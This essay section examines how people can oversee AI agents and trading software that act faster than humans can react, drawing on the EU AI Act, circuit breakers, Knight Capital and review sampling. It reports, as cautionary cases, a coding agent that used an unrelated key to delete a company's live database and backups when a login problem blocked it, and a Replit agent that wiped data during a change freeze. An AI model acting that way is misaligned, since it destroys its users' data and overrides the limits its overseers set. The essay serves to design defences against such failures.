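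### Emotion and fatigue under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. It does not cover fatigue. The European Commission's guidelines list detecting fatigue in professional pilots among the practices that remain legal, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*.

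Mental workload isn't obviously an emotion either, so the ban probably doesn't cover a workload gauge. It would cover a frustration gauge unless the employer had a medical or safety reason for using one. Stress is harder to classify because it is partly physical and partly emotional.

The boundary can produce odd results. The ban applies only to biometric data, which according to the law firm Freshfields includes typing patterns. It would therefore cover software that inferred an engineer's anger from her typing rhythm, but not software that inferred it from the words she typed. Freshfields also reports that the Commission reads the ban as covering intentions. Taken literally, that could include an EEG system that detects when a professional driver is about to brake, though the safety exception would presumably allow it.

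A gauge that is legal may still count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act covers AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. An adaptive system that reassigns an engineer's requests according to how she is coping could well qualify. If it does, Article 14 will require human oversight of the system itself. The engineer could not be the only overseer, because the system intervenes when it rates her as unfit to judge.

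## What can a person still decide when nobody could react in time?

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds and a single command. The agent, a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in a test version of the software. When a login problem blocked it, the agent found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that held the live data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

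Nobody could have read and stopped the command in time, so no sensor, summary or implant would have helped. But people had made the important decisions earlier. Someone had created a key that could delete live data, and Railway let a program use it without asking for confirmation. The backups were stored close enough to the database for the same command to erase them. Railway had also kept separate disaster backups, and it later restored the data.

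People can still make some decisions at their own pace about a system that acts in milliseconds. They can limit what it can do, set the conditions under which it stops automatically, choose which actions must wait for approval, and review its actions afterwards.

### Limits set in advance

A limit is reliable only if something other than the agent enforces it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent explicit safety rules. In 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a customer's data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). That agent had also been told not to proceed without human approval. In both cases the rules were only text, which an agent can read and still violate. A key without permission to delete anything would have blocked the deletion however the agent interpreted its instructions. SecureWorld's *When the Machine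 Guesses* recommends such keys, along with separate keys for test and live systems and backups in a separate account.

Financial regulators already require enforced limits on trading software. The US rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at a broker without adequate controls. Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, after a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, an old program on that server began sending orders without counting how many had gone through. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

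Knight's staff were on the loop throughout. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then failed in the same way.

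Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit that blocked orders would have ended the episode within about a second. Even someone who disconnected the system after a minute would have let through almost $150 million. The SEC also found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they had to work this out while the losses grew.

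### How trading halts work

Stock exchanges have the most mature automatic stop. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges kept adjusting the thresholds. In October 1997, a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour and a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day. The industry thought this was excessive, and the exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%.

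This threshold turned out to be too high in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which prompted the present rules. By 2:45 p.m. the Dow was down about 9%, and it recovered much of the loss within minutes. Some shares sold for one cent, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The fall stayed below 10%, so it never triggered the market-wide halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules didn't allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

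A much smaller automatic stop did operate at 2:45:28, when software at the Chicago exchange CME paused trading for five seconds in a widely traded contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that regulators found selling pressure eased after the pause and prices began to recover. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. If it did, it probably worked without human judgement, because five seconds is too short for a trader to find out what is happening.

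The present market-wide halts last long enough for people to use the time:

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

A separate rule, the LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan, pauses trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

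In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, software halted trading four times in ten days when the index hit the 7% threshold. On 16 March the halt came one second after trading opened. Each time the index neared the threshold, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators and kept it open until every share was trading again. People used the halts to coordinate the restart.

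CME was an exception because its staff halted trading manually when they heard the announcement on the call. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts traded. The staff had advance warning and no judgement to make, so the delay shows how slow even a well-prepared human response can be.

### Do halts help?

The Working Group concluded that the March 2020 halts calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time, and prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed. But the group consisted of the exchanges that run the halts and advisers from large trading firms. Extreme volatility also tends to subside by itself, so the drop after the halts is weak evidence that they caused it.

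*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* estimated the halts' effect with a comparison group. The halts made prices more volatile and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest.

Trading halts can do harm before they begin. Traders who expect the market to close may rush to sell while they can, which pushes prices towards the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled this "magnet effect" and found that US market data fitted the model's predictions. China's experience also suggests that a tight threshold can backfire. According to MIT Sloan, China introduced a 5% threshold in January 2016 and quickly abandoned it after it stopped trading on two of the first four days.

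The Working Group saw no magnet effect in March 2020. It noted that on 11 March the index fell by 6.07% but did not reach the 7% that triggers a halt. This is weak evidence, since a magnet effect would make a halt more likely, not certain. There is strong evidence that halts can stop a fast market and give people time, but mixed evidence on whether they leave the market better off.

A threshold can also become unsuitable when conditions change. South Korea stops trading for 20 minutes when its main share index falls more than 8%. Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) reported that, by mid-July 2026, seven of the 13 halts on record had happened that year. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported an eighth on 29 July, and Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8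 pct* (2026) reported another on 15 October. These halts may all have been justified in such a volatile year. But if an AI agent stopped this often, its overseers might start restarting it without looking, just as approval fatigue leads people to click through prompts.

### What AI agents lack

Trading halts depend on several conditions that AI agents mostly don't meet:

| Trading halts | AI agents |
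|---|---|
| Software checks one public number every second | No single number measures harm |
| The stop covers every US exchange | A company can usually stop only its own agents |
| Orders can safely wait | A stopped agent may leave a database half converted |
| Exchanges can cancel trades | Nobody can take back a leaked file |
| The industry rehearses four times a year | Each company decides whether to rehearse |

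Exchanges can cancel trades after an emergency, so a trading halt can come slightly late and still prevent most of the harm. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the March 2020 halts had begun. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR.

A company can create some of these conditions for its own agents. It can track deletions, spending and messages to outsiders, stop every agent when any total passes a threshold, and practise restarting them. This would work well against a fault like Knight's, which repeated millions of times. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, because a single command did all the damage.

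### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

To prevent a single disastrous action, a company has to make it impossible or make it wait for a person. If every action waits, the reviewer is soon overwhelmed. The usual solution is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Let it run and check a sample later | Let it run, with a cap on how many |
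| High stakes | Save a copy first, then let it run with an automatic stop | Wait for a person's approval, or forbid it |

Renaming a variable in a test file belongs in the top left. Sending a routine appointment reminder belongs in the top right, and a cap would stop the agent from sending 10,000 of them. Updating a live website belongs in the bottom left if the old version is ready to restore. Deleting the only copy of a customer database belongs in the bottom right.

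Few actions may need approval under such a scheme. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The engineer with 20 agents receives 120 requests an hour, or 960 in an eight-hour day. If 0.8% of those requests were for irreversible actions and only those needed approval, she would have about eight decisions a day. She could spend ten minutes on each and still have most of the day left.

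The 0.8% is a rough guide. Claude judged each action without seeing the rest of the agent's work, and the share could be much higher for agents that handle payments or patient records. Some reversible actions should also require a person's approval because they could do serious harm before anyone undoes them.

Human overseers don't currently seem to focus on the most difficult work. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, but approving one-line edits leaves a person less time to review anything else.

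The sorting can go wrong too. If software recognises 90% of irreversible actions, the engineer's agents will carry out almost four a week without approval. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, so a sorter that relied on the agent's description of its task could have rated the deletion as harmless. Sorting by what a key can reach is safer. Cursor reports that only a small share of its agents' actions need review by a classifier, because lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (closed-off environments) already cover many of them. This saves effort but is safe only if the sandbox contains no key to the live system.

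Companies can also make more actions reversible. If "delete" hides a file for 30 days before erasing it, the time to harm grows from milliseconds to a month. Some harms can't be delayed this way, and a series of reversible steps can still add up to something irreversible, such as a decision that a customer has already acted on.

### What a random sample can find

Reviewing a sample afterwards can show whether the limits and the sorting work. If a reviewer checks a randomly chosen share q of all actions, and k of them are bad, the chance that her sample contains at least one bad action is approximately

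1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With a 5% sample and 20 bad actions, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For the engineer's 960 daily requests, a 5% sample means 48 reviews, which take 36 minutes at 45 seconds each. But a bad action in the sample helps only if she recognises it. The last column shows her chances if she recognises half of the bad actions she reviews:

| Bad actions | Chance that a 5% sample contains one | Chance that she finds one |
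|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |

Sampling works for repeated faults because one discovery can lead to the rest. If an agent keeps issuing refunds to the wrong customers, the engineer needs to find only one to search for the others and correct the cause. On average, a 5% sample would first include one at about the twentieth mistake. The same sample has a 95% chance of missing a single catastrophic action, and finding that action afterwards doesn't undo it.

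She can improve her chances of catching a bad action by checking risky actions more often. Suppose software marks a tenth of all actions as risky and she spends half of her 48 reviews on them. If all 20 bad actions are in that tenth, her sample is almost certain to contain one. If none are, the chance falls from 64% to about 43%, so she should keep checking some of the actions that look safe. The computer should choose the sample, because some of Faas's graders, when left to choose, picked the tests that were easiest to grade.

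A review also has to lead to a broad enough correction. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after an emergency drill. The company made changes to prevent that particular mistake, but the SEC found that it didn't consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, as one of them did ten months later.

### Where augmentation fits

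Tools that support human overseers become more useful once dangerous actions have to wait for a person's approval. An engineer who makes eight important decisions a day needs to be rested, well informed and prepared to refuse, but she no longer needs to be fast.

She also doesn't have to watch a screen for hours, so her employer can arrange short review sessions with breaks. Mackworth's experiments support this for people looking for rare signals, but they don't show how long software review sessions should be.

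Sensors can also be less accurate here, because a false alarm does little harm if it only suggests a break before the next review. No experiment described so far has tested whether using sensors this way improves decisions, and a rule against reviewing late in a long shift might work just as well.

The evidence for summaries is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist helped people find errors sooner, but not find more of them. A summary may be more useful if ordinary software produces it independently of the agent. Before a deletion, for instance, it could show how many live customers use the data and whether a separate backup exists. Knight's monitoring screen could have shown the $2 million limit next to the position.

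Planted test errors have better evidence behind them, though it comes from visual search. Airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they missed one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the extra misses with short practice sessions in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback.

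The practice mainly made people more willing to report a target, so it is also likely to cause more false alarms. The extra false alarms are acceptable if the engineer has eight requests a day, but a heavy burden if she has 960.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and also find 12 real ones. They probably missed about three of roughly 15 real errors. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The software must block any planted command that a reviewer approves, or the test will cause the damage it is meant to prevent.

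### The case against slowing down

Waiting for a person to decide holds up valuable work. MIT Sloan's Hui Chen, one of the economists who modelled the magnet effect, points out that many investors have legitimate reasons to trade during a halt. Similarly, most of the agent actions that wait for approval are harmless. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that businesses will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and waiting for people would then hold up far more work.

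The agent time lost to approvals depends mostly on how many actions have to wait. Twenty agents do 160 hours of work in an eight-hour day. If eight actions each hold up one agent for ten minutes, the company loses less than 1% of that time. If the engineer reviews them only at midday and at the end of the day, the average wait is two hours and the loss is 10%. In the earlier example, where every request had to wait, agents spent more than a third of their time waiting or under review. So the objection is strong when every action needs approval, but much weaker when only a few do and they are reviewed promptly.

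Competition is harder to deal with. During the 2010 flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange used its own mechanism to slow trading in falling shares, but orders went to other exchanges that were still trading at full speed. The CFTC and SEC reported that some people thought this had made the falls worse, while others thought the mechanism had helped. An AI company that adds delays could likewise lose customers to a faster rival without making the world much safer.

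The exchanges dealt with this by adopting common rules, which regulators approved. AI developers have no equivalent agreement on when agents must stop. But a company that uses agents often has its own reasons to slow them down, because it bears much of the loss when they destroy its data. Knight's shareholders would have gained from an enforced limit even if no other broker had one. The case for regulation is strongest where the harm falls on outsiders, since a company can then profit from speed while others suffer from its mistakes.

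In some emergencies, waiting for a person's approval can allow serious harm. Suppose an agent protecting a hospital's network detects malware encrypting patient records. If it waits ten minutes for approval, the records may be lost. The hospital can decide beforehand that the agent may disconnect an office computer at once, because someone can reconnect it later. It can also forbid the agent to disconnect equipment that keeps a patient alive. Staff who know the wards should write these rules and rehearse them, since nobody will have time to discuss them during an attack.

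Automatic stops can also make an emergency worse. Markets Media reports that mechanisms meant to limit volatility contributed to the disruption of US markets on 24 August 2015. Stopping a system is not always safe, so the stop needs as much testing as the system it controls.

Sometimes both acting and waiting could cause irreversible harm within seconds. When a car detects a pedestrian, for example, the driver has no time to approve braking. Slowing the decision down wouldn't help, so people must either let the machine act or not use it for that task. They can still make that choice in advance, based on tests and accident records.
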